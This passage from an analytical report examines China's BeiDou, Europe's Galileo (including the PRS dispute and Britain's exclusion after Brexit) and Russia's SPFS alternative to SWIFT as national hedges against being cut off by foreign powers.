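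| BeiDou-3 | 2017–2020 | July 2020 | World | 30 | 3.6 m |

Since BeiDou-2, receivers have only had to pick up signals, not send them, as with GPS. BeiDou's orbits differ from those of GPS. Of the 30 satellites in BeiDou-3, 24 circle the Earth at medium height and six stay over the Asian side. With this design, service is better in China than in the rest of the world, and China could offer a regional service eight years before the global one was ready.

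Foreign technology was important to BeiDou's development. The first BeiDou-2 satellite carried only Chinese atomic clocks and had timing problems. Later satellites added backup clocks from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. By 2015, Chinese state media were claiming that 98% of the parts in the newest satellites came from China. Russia's GLONASS, by contrast, came to use more foreign parts.

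China launched the last satellite needed for global coverage on June 23, 2020, and declared the service open on July 31. GPS World's *BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in 2024* records the launch of two more on September 19, 2024, and *China's BeiDou navigation system* (Liu, 2024) calls them the final pair for the third generation. Published totals differ depending on whether they count satellites launched or satellites in operation. China has launched 60 since the second generation began, while *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023) counted 45 in operation, against 31 for GPS. China plans to start launching a successor system around 2029 and to finish it by 2035.

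China has never published full accounts for BeiDou. Wilson gives $2.57 billion for 1994–2012 and a planned $6.41–8.02 billion for 2013–2020, a total of $9–10.6 billion. These figures are less precise than they look, because they are 16 billion yuan and 40–50 billion yuan converted at the exchange rate of the time. Pollpeter and colleagues give 60 billion yuan up to 2020, which is within the same range, and both estimates may well come from the same Chinese statements. Neither source makes clear whether the total includes launches, ground stations, military receivers and subsidies to receiver makers, and neither covers spending since 2020.

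If the planned figures are about right, China spent $0.8–1 billion a year during the eight years it was building the global system. Pollpeter and colleagues remark that this is similar to what other countries spend, so China's supposed cost advantage in space did not show up here. Although China started later, BeiDou took 34 years to reach global service, counting from 1986, while GPS took 22 from its official start.

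### Who uses it, and who would miss it

Chinese users adopted BeiDou slowly. In 2010 GPS still had 95% of the country's receiver market, and the cheapest Chinese BeiDou receiver cost several times as much as a comparable GPS one. The government therefore required BeiDou receivers on 80% of buses and trucks in nine provinces and on all new heavy trucks, and subsidised them for fishing boats. By 2015 BeiDou had close to 20% of the market.

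Chip makers did more than the mandates to spread BeiDou. In 2013, Qualcomm, the largest supplier of navigation chips, provided parts for the first phone to use both GPS and BeiDou, a Samsung model for the Chinese market. According to Wilson, adding support for another constellation takes one to two years of software work but very little extra hardware. By early 2016, reportedly a third of the smartphones China exported could receive BeiDou.

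According to the latest official figures, China's satellite navigation industry had an output of $79.9 billion in 2024, and Space War reports over a trillion BeiDou location services a day and exports of BeiDou products to more than 140 countries and regions. The output figure covers the whole industry, including products that also use GPS, and the BeiDou signal itself earns no revenue. Output was about $25 billion in 2015, so it has grown by around 14% a year, well below the 20–30% that the industry association then predicted. A trillion services a day is about 700 for every person in China, so most must be automatic requests by apps and vehicles.

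*China's Navigation System Was Born From Rage. Now It's Winning*, in the Indian newsletter Sharp by Swarajya, gives a figure of 288 million smartphones that support BeiDou. China buys about that many smartphones in a year, so the figure is probably one year's sales rather than the number in use.

Nearly all of this use is by default. A new phone uses BeiDou together with GPS, and usually with Galileo and GLONASS too. Wilson cites a European survey from 2015 in which every receiver that used more than one constellation used GPS. If BeiDou failed, most people's location readings would become slightly less accurate. The people most likely to rely on BeiDou alone are those who need something the other systems don't offer, such as fishing crews who use it to send text messages far from any phone mast, and parts of the Chinese military.

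This still gives China a fallback, as GLONASS gives Russia, but the user figures are poor evidence of anyone having left GPS.

### What it is worth in a war

There is little public information about China's ballistic and cruise missiles, but Wilson judges that they almost certainly work with both GPS and BeiDou. This would let their operators switch to BeiDou if the United States denied them GPS. BeiDou also lets China attack an opponent's access to GPS without crippling its own forces.

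Owning navigation satellites protects a state from being cut off by a foreign operator, but it gives much less protection against jamming, because the signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. Stephen Chen reports in *Chinese military researchers seek to draw electronic warfare lessons from Ukraine jamming* that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, jamming disrupted BeiDou in the war zone along with GPS, Galileo and GLONASS. It affected the civilian signals first and the military bands within two weeks.

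In March 2026, Al Jazeera suggested that Iran was using BeiDou for its drones and missiles and that BeiDou could filter out jamming. In RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026), the navigation engineer Todd Humphreys finds it plausible that Iran uses BeiDou, but not that BeiDou can filter out jamming, because extra satellites do little against a jammer and even interfere slightly with one another. He would be more surprised if China had given Iran the codes for its military signal. Without those codes, Iran would be in the position China was in with GPS, relying on a civilian signal that a foreign power could degrade or jam.

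### Influence abroad

China began promoting BeiDou to other governments before it had global coverage. In 2013 it signed an agreement with Thailand worth about 2 billion yuan ($297 million) to bring BeiDou into disaster relief, power distribution and transport. Chinese aid reportedly paid for most of it. Subsidised deals with Brunei, Laos and Pakistan followed, for both military and civilian government users. These deals allowed China to build ground stations in the three countries to measure errors in the satellite signals and send out corrections.

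The offer has practical value for many of these countries. Sewall and colleagues count two of the 16 GPS monitoring stations in Africa, two in South America and none in Southeast Asia. BeiDou and its ground stations give the most accurate service available in several regions, and China sells it together with mobile networks, ports and other infrastructure.

The Diplomat goes further and argues that countries that depend on BeiDou will avoid angering Beijing over Taiwan or the South China Sea, for fear of being cut off. This is hard to believe for the plain signal, since nearly every receiver would go on using GPS. The argument is stronger for the correction services and for equipment that works only with them. For example, a port whose cranes steer by centimetre-level corrections from Chinese-run stations would have no replacement ready.

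Other governments have worried about surveillance. In 2016 Taiwan's science ministry warned that BeiDou could be used to track phones through hidden software, and considered a ban on devices that use it. Engineers whom Wilson interviewed, including one at Qualcomm, said that an ordinary phone only receives BeiDou's signal and that they knew of no practical way to plant software through it. They saw a risk in terminals that use the messaging service, because those also transmit, as every BeiDou-1 terminal had to.

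## Galileo: a hedge against an ally, and Britain's loss of the secure service

Russia and China built their systems as protection against a country they might one day fight. Most of the governments behind Galileo were NATO allies of the United States and relied on it for their defence. They had little reason to expect a wartime cut-off of GPS, so they justified a duplicate mainly as a way to control the signal and earn money from it.

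### What the Commission and France wanted

The European Commission's policy paper *Galileo* (February 1999) argued that European aircraft and ships would soon depend for their safety on satellites outside European control. It also argued that users might face charges later, when building an alternative would take too long, and that European firms would struggle to compete in a market the Commission expected to reach €40 billion by 2005.

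The Commission was initially open to developing a system with other powers. It thought this was in principle the cheapest option, provided that Europe got firm guarantees against disruption, a full part in design and operation, a role in control and a fair chance for its industry. The United States offered technical cooperation but would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. Russia offered something close to full partnership in a civil system based on GLONASS, which was then in decline. The Commission therefore recommended a European constellation that was independent of GPS but worked with it, and left room for a Russian role. If the United States had offered a share of control, it would probably have been much harder to persuade finance ministries to pay for Galileo.

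The worry that the United States might charge for GPS was the weakest part of the case for Galileo, since GPS has stayed free. The Commission also admitted that Galileo would need public money as long as GPS was free. One of its ideas for raising revenue was a levy on receivers, which would have made European users pay even if the United States never charged for GPS.

Galileo was officially a civil system, but by 2002 defence had become more prominent. The Commission warned in a note, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), that Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years if it abandoned Galileo, because every land, air and sea system would come to use satellite navigation. It also complained that an American company refused to sell the encryption chips for secure receivers separately, offering only complete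 receivers at 10 to 50 times the price. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

The Commission and Chirac feared that Europe would slowly lose standing and industry. Neither cited a case in which the United States had denied GPS to Europe, whereas Chinese writers cite the Yinhe as a case of denial to China. With a cut-off unlikely, the case for Galileo under the insurance rule depended on bargaining power and benefits to industry, which are hard to quantify.

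### Wolfowitz's letter

Galileo's planners wanted an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), for police, emergency services, security forces and the military. A receiver needs current keys to use it, so the operator can exclude a single user by withholding keys, which isn't possible with an open signal. The Commission intended PRS to keep working in a crisis, when governments might have denied other services to everyone.

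The United States was planning a new military signal for GPS, the M-code, and wanted to keep it apart from all civil signals. In a letter to European defence ministers on December 1, 2001, Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, asked the Europeans to stay out of the M-code's part of the spectrum and to find out whether Galileo would have "military features". AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the copy addressed to the Belgian minister, and a defence minister's answer in Hansard (2002) confirms that Britain received a letter too.

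The objection had a sound technical basis. A jammer transmits noise on a chosen frequency and drowns out other signals on it. Encryption stops an enemy from reading a signal but does not protect it from noise. American commanders planned to jam civil signals in a war zone to deny them to the enemy, while their own troops navigated by M-code. If PRS used the same frequencies as M-code, they could not jam PRS without also jamming M-code. The EU later made the same complaint about BeiDou's planned military signals.

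The two sides disagreed about whether anyone would ever need to jam PRS. According to the Commission's note, the Americans thought that enemies or terrorists could exploit any non-military signal. The Commission answered that encryption and control by European governments would prevent them from using PRS. That may have been true, but the Pentagon would have had to rely on the key management of 15 governments, soon to be 25. The Commission's answer also didn't address what would happen if Europe and the United States disagreed about a war.

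The Commission suspected a commercial motive and wrote that the letter seemed meant to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation. American officials did have trade worries, and in March 2002 the State Department's International Information Programs office opposed any European rules that would force people to use Galileo at the expense of GPS manufacturers. But the military concern was also real, since the final agreement dealt with it in great technical detail.

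Wolfowitz wanted the defence ministers to pass on his concerns before their transport colleagues met in early December. The transport ministers failed to agree on Galileo at that meeting, and an EU summit then put off the decision until March 2002. Loyola de Palacio, the commissioner in charge, publicly blamed American pressure, but the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) attributes the delay to long arguments among member states about military use and private funding. The governments approved full development in March 2002, 15 months later than planned.

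### The 2004 agreement

The talks took more than two years. According to an American cable published by Scoop, a senior Italian diplomat, Gianfranco Aragona, insisted at a July 2003 meeting that classified talks take place between the United States and the European Community rather than in NATO. Presumably the Europeans preferred to negotiate as one party. By January 2004, the U.S. Department of State's *United States Efforts to Establish a Mutually Beneficial Cooperative Relationship* (2004) was describing a deal based on "signal separation". The two sides signed the agreement in Ireland on June 26, 2004.

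The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011), first settled which frequencies each signal would use. Signals of the type used here put most of their power into two humps, at equal distances above and below a central frequency of 1,575.42 MHz. An annex fixes each signal's subcarrier frequency, which sets how far the humps lie from the centre, and its code rate, which sets how far each hump spreads on either side of its own middle. The M-code has a subcarrier frequency of 10.23 MHz and a code rate of 5.115 MHz, so its humps run from 5.1 to 15.3 MHz away from the centre.

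| Signal | Middle of each hump, distance from the centre | Extent of each hump |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo open service, and later civil GPS | 1.0 MHz | 0–2.0 MHz |
| GPS military signal (M-code) | 10.2 MHz | 5.1–15.3 MHz |
| Galileo PRS | 15.3 MHz | 12.8–17.9 MHz |

The middle of the PRS hump falls where the M-code hump drops to zero. The two still overlap between 12.8 and 15.3 MHz, but the M-code is weak there. A jammer aimed at the outer half of the PRS hump would leave the M-code almost untouched, and one aimed at the centre of the band would block the civil signals of both systems and spare both secure ones. Europe kept its encrypted service, but on frequencies where the United States could jam it. The agreement allows such jamming because the ban on interference does not apply locally in areas of military operations.

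The next provisions made the systems work together. GPS and Galileo each keep their own time. When a receiver uses satellites from both, the clock term c·b in the position equation becomes c·(b + g) for each Galileo satellite, where b is the receiver's clock error and g is the difference between the two system times. A difference of 10 billionths of a second would cause a 3-metre error in the distance to each Galileo satellite. The receiver could treat g as a fifth unknown, but would then need a fifth satellite, which may not be visible in a narrow street. The two sides agreed that each system would broadcast the difference, so that receivers could use any four satellites. They also agreed to use closely matching map coordinates and a common design for the open civil signal.

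The agreement also requires a side that wants to change one of its signals to notify the other in writing. The other side then has three months to raise concerns about security or interference. If it does, the two sides must check the new signal against agreed tests. Some of those tests are classified, and only EU members that have a security agreement with the United States have full access to them. Europe gave up some freedom over its own system in exchange for a say in future GPS signals, though neither side has a simple veto.

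On trade, each side promised to consult the other before making its own system compulsory, to give the other's manufacturers the information they need to build receivers, and to try to keep open signals free of charge. Both may still restrict open signals for national security. A cut-off therefore remained possible under the agreement, and Europe still needed its own satellites to protect itself against one.

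The United States refused in 1999 to share control of GPS, but in 2004 it accepted joint rules on signals with Europe, which had no navigation satellite in orbit. The mere prospect of Galileo seems to have given Europe bargaining power, although the Americans got most of what they wanted on jamming. The agreement took full legal effect only on December 12, 2011, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (2012). Either side can leave with a year's notice.

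### How private investors dropped out

In November 2000 the Commission expected Galileo to need no public subsidy from 2007 onwards. Under a contract called a concession, private companies would pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, run the system and earn the money back from users. The Commission had noted in 1999 that charging users would be difficult because they could already use GPS for free.

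Two groups of companies competed for the concession. In February 2005 the public body in charge could not choose between them, and that June it let them merge and bid together, which ended the competition. Some governments then blocked the talks for the second half of 2005 because they disagreed about which companies would join the merged group and where its headquarters and control centres would go. Negotiations began in January 2006 and stalled a year later. In *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007), the European Commission asked governments to decide how to go on, and they agreed to pay for the whole system from the EU budget. Part of the money came from unspent farm funds, according to *EU satnav project ill-conceived* (2009).

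The European Court of Auditors called the partnership plan unrealistic and inadequately prepared. It also found that governments had intervened on behalf of their national industries and that the resulting compromises caused delays and extra costs. The estimated cost of development and deployment rose by two-thirds between 2000 and 2007, while the public share tripled, from €1.8 billion to €5.58 billion.

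| Date or period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | First estimate for building the system | €2.2–2.9 billion |
| 2000 | Definition, development and deployment | €3.33 billion |
| 2007 | The same phases | €5.58 billion |
| 2014–2020 | EU budget for Galileo and EGNOS, including operation | €7.1 billion |
| 2021–2027 | EU budget for Galileo and EGNOS, including new satellites | €9.0 billion |

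The later budgets do not separate Galileo from EGNOS, a European network that corrects GPS signals. With the €1.94 billion allocated up to 2007 and the €3.4 billion budgeted for the years to 2013, the total to 2027 is about €21 billion. This includes years of running costs, so not all of the increase over the first estimates is an overrun. French national auditors found a similar pattern of growth partway through the programme, from $5 billion to $14.2 billion, according to Spatial Source's *Galileo over budget 13 years behind schedule*.

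The Commission had planned to begin commercial operation in 2008. Initial services began in December 2016, and the first generation of satellites was still being launched ten years later. ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026) reported in July that four of these satellites had yet to be launched. The delays had little effect on ordinary users, who had GPS throughout, and that probably made it easier for governments to let the quarrels continue.

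### Outage, adoption and the unfinished secure service

Galileo's navigation and timing services failed for about six days in July 2019, after a fault in the ground equipment that calculates time and orbits. Most people noticed nothing because their phones went on using GPS. As in the 12-hour GLONASS breakdown of 2014, the duplicate system failed while GPS kept working, but Galileo's failure lasted much longer.

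ESA now speaks of billions of Galileo users. As with BeiDou, most of them bought a phone that happens to receive several constellations. European law has also contributed by requiring Galileo-compatible receivers in the emergency-call units of new car models since 2018 and in smartphones since 2022. The rules still allow devices to use GPS. The European Court of Auditors' *EU space programmes Galileo and Copernicus* (2021) found that the EU had no comprehensive strategy for getting people to use its space services and no reliable way to measure their benefits. By then the EU had spent about €18 billion on its space programmes, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

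Europe has also relied on foreign rockets to launch Galileo satellites. ESA lists four rockets that have carried them, including the Russian-designed Soyuz and the American Falcon 9. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Europe lost access to Soyuz, and its own Ariane 6 was late. Agence Europe's *European Commission satisfied with EU space programme* reports that the Commission saw the lack of a European launcher as a threat to the EU's autonomy. Ariane 6 carried its first pair of Galileo satellites on December 17, 2025. ESA has since raised its order for second-generation satellites to 16, with the first launch planned for 2028 and the last deliveries in 2031, according to Großwald's *ESA orders four more Galileo Second Generation satellites* (2026).

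PRS, the part of Galileo most relevant to a cut-off in wartime, has taken longest. Member states began testing it in 2013 on the four satellites then in orbit (SatNews, *European Space Agency (ESA)—Member Involvement With Galileo (Constellation)*, 2013). The EU wanted to declare it operational by the end of 2025 but missed that date. Wall's *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* reports that some paperwork was unfinished, although the satellites and ground equipment were ready. In February 2026 the Commission expected the signal's security accreditation "soon", de Selding reported. The European Commission's letter to Estonia, *Request for a language waiver* (2026), shows that it was also drafting rules for how member states may use the service.

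In mid-2026 the EU's space agency, EUSPA (2026), reorganised to run secure services around the clock and said the start of PRS was approaching. Some 25 years after Wolfowitz's letter about the PRS signal, European governments had still not begun formal use of it. Chip makers spread the open signal, but a secure service needs special receivers, key management and the agreement of every government that will use it.

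### Britain on the outside

Britain helped pay for and build Galileo. A company in Surrey made the navigation equipment for most of the first-generation satellites, and British firms worked on the security of PRS. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU put these arrangements in question. EU rules, which Britain had helped write, reserved security-sensitive work on PRS for firms in member states and let outside countries use the service only under a special agreement.

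The EU applied the rules while Britain was still a member. British companies faced exclusion from new secure contracts, and in 2018 the EU decided to move the backup site of Galileo's security centre, which monitors the system and manages access to PRS, from southern England to Spain. EUSPA now lists the centre's two sites as Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris, and San Martín de la Vega, near Madrid.

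Britain might have negotiated permission to use PRS, but Theresa May's government did not think that was enough. An outside user would depend on the EU for its keys and could not inspect the design or vote on changes. Britain would have been in much the same position as Europe was with GPS in 1999, using a system that a friendly power could deny to it. The EU had reason to worry that an exception for Britain would weaken its control over who knows the secrets of PRS.

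In August 2018 Theresa May's government announced £92 million for a study of a British satellite constellation. Estimates of the cost of building one ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion. The announcement came during the negotiations on Britain's departure from the EU and may have been partly meant to show that Britain had an alternative. If so, it did not persuade the EU to change its terms.

The government dropped the plan in September 2020. Tyson (2020), in *UK government reboots independent GPS plans*, puts the price of the abandoned system at £5 billion. The study had cost £64 million, according to official figures cited in *Beam me up, Scotty!* (2020), a blog post that also mentions a six-year lease on central London offices for a programme that lasted 18 months. The official announcement, reproduced in UKspace's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK*, described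 the change as a "reset" towards newer and more innovative ideas.

### Why Britain did not build its own

A British system looks cheap on the government's figures. The UK Space Agency's *Space Based PNT Programme* (positioning, navigation and timing) puts the cost of losing satellite navigation at about £1 billion a day. A £5 billion constellation that lasted 15 years would cost about £0.33 billion a year, before running costs. If it avoided 80% of the loss from a 30-day outage, it would break even if the chance of such an outage were 1.4% a year.

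The figure of £1 billion a day looks high, however, because the same agency estimates that satellite navigation directly supports about £254 billion of British output a year, or £0.7 billion a day. The larger problem is that the figure is the cost of losing every constellation at once, while the EU took away only PRS and the work that went with it. British phones, ships and power grids kept the open signals of Galileo and GPS, and the EU could not switch off Galileo's open signal for Britain alone. An event that disabled all the existing systems, such as widespread jamming or a severe solar storm, would probably affect similar British satellites too. If a British constellation avoided 10% of the loss instead of 80%, the break-even chance would rise to 11% a year.

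The remaining use was military, which was the purpose of PRS. As a close American ally, Britain already had access to the encrypted signals of GPS, and it kept that access after losing PRS. PRS was not yet in service, and would have given Britain a second secure source in case GPS failed. A country that trusted the United States less might have valued PRS much more, which is probably the main reason France and Britain saw the matter so differently.

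Cost also mattered more once Britain could no longer share it with more than two dozen countries. Britain would have had to pay for a whole system to replace the part of Galileo it had lost.

### Timing signals and a smaller constellation

After 2020 the government looked at ways to reduce its dependence on satellites of any kind. GPS World's *With new space program, UK continues march to more holistic PNT* (2020) lists a National Timing Centre, which distributes time from atomic clocks on the ground, and a radio signal called eLoran from a transmitter at Anthorn in north-west England. Ground signals like eLoran are far stronger than those from space, which makes them much harder to jam. One transmitter can supply the accurate time that phone networks and power grids need, but finding a position takes several.

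Britain also bought into OneWeb, a bankrupt operator of broadband satellites, in 2020. OneWeb's satellites were not designed for navigation, but eoPortal quotes an assessment that they might add resilience because they broadcast on very different frequencies from GPS and Galileo. Between October 2020 and November 2021, the UK Space Agency studied several satellite designs. It considered services including one for critical infrastructure with restricted access and extra protection, much like PRS.

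None of this led to a decision to build. In October 2023 ministers presented a policy framework, recorded in Hansard (2023), that included a navigation device based on quantum sensors, plans for more training in the field, and a promise to "investigate possible options for a UK sovereign regional satellite system". A regional system would need fewer satellites than a global one, as BeiDou's second generation did, but it would not serve British forces everywhere. The government has since worked mainly on timing and ground-based signals, and the UK Space Agency pursues the framework partly through the navigation programmes of ESA, which Britain did not leave. As of 2026 Britain has no navigation satellites of its own, and its forces still rely on GPS.

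## SPFS: Russia's replacement for SWIFT messaging

Russia began work on a replacement for SWIFT in 2014. It had better evidence that it might be cut off than the builders of any of the navigation systems had, because European politicians were openly proposing to disconnect Russian banks and SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

### Iran in 2012 and the proposals of 2014

SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks on March 17, 2012, two days after announcing the move. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reports that Iranian institutions were involved in about 2 million international payments over the network in 2010. Swift (2012) called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" and stressed that, as a Belgian company, it had to obey the EU. Many of the banks regained access in January 2016, after the nuclear deal. Two days is too short to build a substitute,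 so a state that wanted one had to start while it still had access.

In late August 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and war broke out in eastern Ukraine, British prime minister David Cameron urged the EU to exclude Russia from SWIFT. Retail Banker International's *UK urges EU to block Russia from SWIFT banking network* (2014) reported that German chancellor Angela Merkel opposed the idea, and according to TASS the EU countries did not support it. On September 18 the European Parliament nonetheless passed a non-binding resolution asking governments to consider it. SWIFT protested that being named in this way "creates immense damage" to its reputation, according to Global Trade Review's *Swift “singled out” in expulsion call*. In October it added that it had no authority to decide on sanctions and was bound by EU law, Pinsent Masons reported. This confirmed to Moscow that EU governments could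 order a cut-off whenever they agreed on one.

By early September, Russian officials had drafted a bill to create a Russian equivalent of SWIFT. The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, started SPFS (the Russian initials for System for Transfer of Financial Messages) in test mode that year. It became fully operational in 2017, according to bne IntelliNews' *G7, EU to target banks with sanctions using Russia's SPFS* (2024). The British proposal had failed, but it gave Russia more than seven years' warning of exclusion from SWIFT.

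Russia had already experienced an actual cut-off with bank cards in March 2014, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for several Russian banks under American sanctions. Russia responded by setting up a national card processor, NSPK, which began processing Visa and Mastercard payments made inside Russia in 2015. At the end of that year, banks began issuing cards under a new Russian brand, Mir. The government later required public employees and pensioners to receive their money on Mir cards, so Mir did not have to compete with Visa for all its users.

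### What SPFS carries

Like SWIFT, SPFS only carries messages between banks. The Bank of Russia notes on its website that banks can use the system efficiently only if they already have correspondent relations with each other.

Suppose a Russian importer owes a supplier in Kazakhstan 50 million tenge. The importer's bank in Moscow can make the payment by sending an SPFS message to a bank in Almaty if it keeps enough tenge in an account there. If it has no tenge, it must buy some or persuade the other side to accept roubles. If the Almaty bank has closed the account for fear of American sanctions, the message still arrives, but there is no account to debit.

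This problem hardly exists inside Russia, because banks can settle in roubles through the central bank. For domestic payments, SWIFT had supplied only the messages, so SPFS could replace it completely.

The Bank of Russia made the switch easy for domestic banks by having SPFS accept messages in SWIFT's formats, so they could keep much of their software. Foreign banks have more to do. According to a Bank of Russia presentation (2024), a foreign bank that wants a direct connection must submit certified Russian translations of its registration documents, install Russian encryption software and lease a secure line from one of two Russian telecom companies. It can avoid most of this by connecting through a "service bureau", an existing member that handles messages for others.

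A foreign bank that joins SPFS also has to trust its operator, the Bank of Russia. About 2,400 financial institutions around the world own SWIFT, and the Swift page on sanctions still lists the Bank of Russia in a forum of central banks that share information on SWIFT's oversight. Neither the shared ownership nor the forum protected Russian banks from exclusion in 2022. SPFS belongs to the central bank of one state, so a foreign member would be at least as exposed to a decision in Moscow as Russian banks were to one in Brussels.

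SPFS charges 1 rouble per message, or 0.8 roubles for users who send at least 500 a day, with no subscription fee and free software. At 2024 exchange rates, a rouble was worth about 1 euro cent, while SWIFT earns about 3.5 cents per message. The cost of building SPFS does not seem to be public, and it is hard to estimate from the fees. A hundred million messages a year would bring in at most 100 million roubles, or roughly $1.1 million. Either SPFS is very cheap to run compared with a satellite constellation, or the central bank pays for most of it.

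Before 2022, Russian banks treated SPFS as a backup. It had around 400 users in March 2022, most of them Russian, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2022). It carried roughly a fifth of domestic financial messages. In its early years it ran only during weekday working hours and limited messages to 20 kilobytes, so a bank with access to SWIFT had little reason to prefer it. By 2024 it ran around the clock and accepted files up to 5 megabytes.

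### Payments inside Russia after the cut-off

On March 2, 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT and similar providers to stop serving seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. Sberbank, the largest, kept its access until June, and Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas, kept it longer. The EU cut off more banks in March and July 2025. In July it also expanded the ban on messaging to cover any transaction with the listed banks, which closed the loophole of reaching them through other channels.

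Domestic payments continued after Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022. Cards that Russian banks had issued under those brands still worked in Russian shops because NSPK was already processing the payments. Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025) reports that 400.6 million of the 515.8 million payment cards at the start of 2025 were Mir cards, and that Mir accounted for two-thirds of card transactions. The central bank has an interest in reporting success, but it could hardly have hidden a general failure of shop payments from the public.

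It is harder to say how much of this was due to SPFS. Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026) reports that SPFS traffic fell by 11% in 2025. The central bank said this was because several large banks had temporarily moved their messages to its main payment system early in the year. If that is right, a few large banks account for much of the traffic on SPFS, and Russia has a second domestic channel that can carry it. Russia could probably have kept domestic payments going in 2022 without SPFS, though moving the big banks to another channel during a crisis would have been riskier than moving them to one they had already tested.

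Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) presents figures from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service as proof that Russia's banks are completely isolated. Russian SWIFT traffic fell to 70 million messages in 2022, 24 million in 2023 and 18 million in 2024. The percentage declines given with these figures imply about 157 million messages in 2021, so traffic fell by nearly nine-tenths in three years.

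The agency has as much interest in showing that sanctions work as the Bank of Russia has in showing that they don't, but its own numbers do not support complete isolation. It counted some 18 million messages in 2024, so many Russian institutions still had access to SWIFT, even though it also counted 93 that SWIFT had disconnected since February 2022. The agency also reported that messages between Russian banks had almost disappeared from the total. Many of these presumably moved to SPFS, as intended, so that part of the fall is a poor measure of how much Russian foreign trade suffered.

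### Foreign members

The Bank of Russia hid its list of SPFS users in April 2022 and now shows it only to users of the system. The public has to rely on the totals the bank chooses to announce.

| Date | All users | Foreign users | Foreign users' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | about 400 | 52 | 12 |
| End of 2023 | 556 | 159 | 20 |
| End of 2024 | 584 | 177 | 24 |
| End of 2025 | 579 | not given | not given |
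| Mid-2026 | 573 | not given | not given |

The reported number of Russian SPFS users rose from about 350 in early 2022 to 407 at the end of 2024, while foreign users rose from 52 to 177. About two-thirds of the growth after the invasion therefore came from abroad. Elvira Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, gave the foreign figures for April 2022. The later figures also come from central bank officials, as reported by Interfax in *Solution will be found for latest EU sanctions against financial messaging system* (2024) and *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025).

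SPFS has 177 foreign members, far fewer than the more than 11,000 institutions on SWIFT, but Russia mainly needs the banks of countries it still trades with. Bloomberg, cited by bne IntelliNews, named China, Belarus, Armenia, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan among the countries with members. Outsiders cannot tell whether these members are large trading banks or small ones near the border, or how many send messages regularly.

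Traffic figures don't help either, because the central bank publishes changes in traffic without separating foreign messages from domestic ones. Bloomberg reported that use of SPFS tripled in 2023. Traffic then grew by 23% in 2024, according to TASS's *Participants from 24 countries connected to Bank of Russia’s Financial Messaging System*. After the 11% fall in 2025, traffic was only about 9% higher than in 2023.

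Russia is still looking for SPFS members. At a Russia–Africa forum in October 2026, Vladimir Putin urged African countries to adopt SPFS and a pan-African payment system, and to let banks open branches in each other's countries. He argued that this would protect their payments from political interference by unfriendly states. Interfax noted in its report on the speech that Russian law had allowed foreign banks to open branches since September 2025, but none had.

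### Sanctions on joining

In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS and barred European companies from dealing with entities that used the system outside Russia. Bloomberg reported that some member states had resisted a complete ban, partly because they worried about relations with other countries. The EU has since gone further. The European Commission's *Financial and business service measures*, a list updated in April 2026, includes bans on dealing with non-Russian banks connected to SPFS and on using Mir cards or Russia's instant payment system.

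The American threat matters more to most foreign banks because of the dollar. On November 21, 2024, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued an alert titled *Sanctions Risk for Foreign Financial Institutions that Join Russian Financial Messaging System*. OFAC treats SPFS as part of Russia's financial sector, so it can sanction a foreign bank for being a member, without proving that the bank handled a forbidden payment. The alert called joining after its publication a "red flag". It also told banks to be careful with other banks that had joined, so a member could lose business with banks that have nothing to do with Russia.

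The more a bank earns from business that needs dollars, the stronger this deterrent is. Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from such business and sanctions would end it for ten years, a loss of $1 billion. If joining SPFS would earn the bank an extra $1 million a year, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of sanctions is below 0.1% a year. A bank that earns just $1 million a year from dollar business would lose $10 million, so it could accept a chance of up to 10% a year for the same gain.

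Secondary sanctions therefore reduce the number of members and keep out the banks most useful to reach, those with the most international business. The banks that remain have little to lose from sanctions. OFAC gave the example of sanctioned Iranian banks, which had joined because they could not freely use SWIFT.

No government could do the same to ordinary users of BeiDou or GLONASS, because they aren't on any membership list. The Bank of Russia hides its list of SPFS members, which gives them some protection but also means that a foreign bank considering whether to join can't see which banks it would reach.

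It is unclear how many banks the alert deterred. After years of growth, membership fell by five in 2025 and by six in the first half of 2026. This decline would be expected if the threat had worked, but some of the departures may be Russian banks that merged or closed, and the central bank has not published the foreign share of members since the end of 2024.

The evidence from Mir is better. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks about deals that would extend the use of Mir outside Russia, and within days large Turkish banks stopped accepting the cards. Many Russian tourists and emigrants were in Turkey at the time, so the banks gave up business by doing this. In its *Russian Financial Market Development Programme for 2026–2028*, the Bank of Russia still lists acceptance of Mir abroad among its aims, but adds that it is also looking for alternatives.

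### How Russia kept paying for imports

Russian companies still buy from China, Turkey and elsewhere more than four years after the first Russian banks lost access to SWIFT. One explanation is that SPFS reduced the effect of the cut-off. Russia had built and tested the system in peacetime and could offer friendly banks a channel that no Western government controlled.

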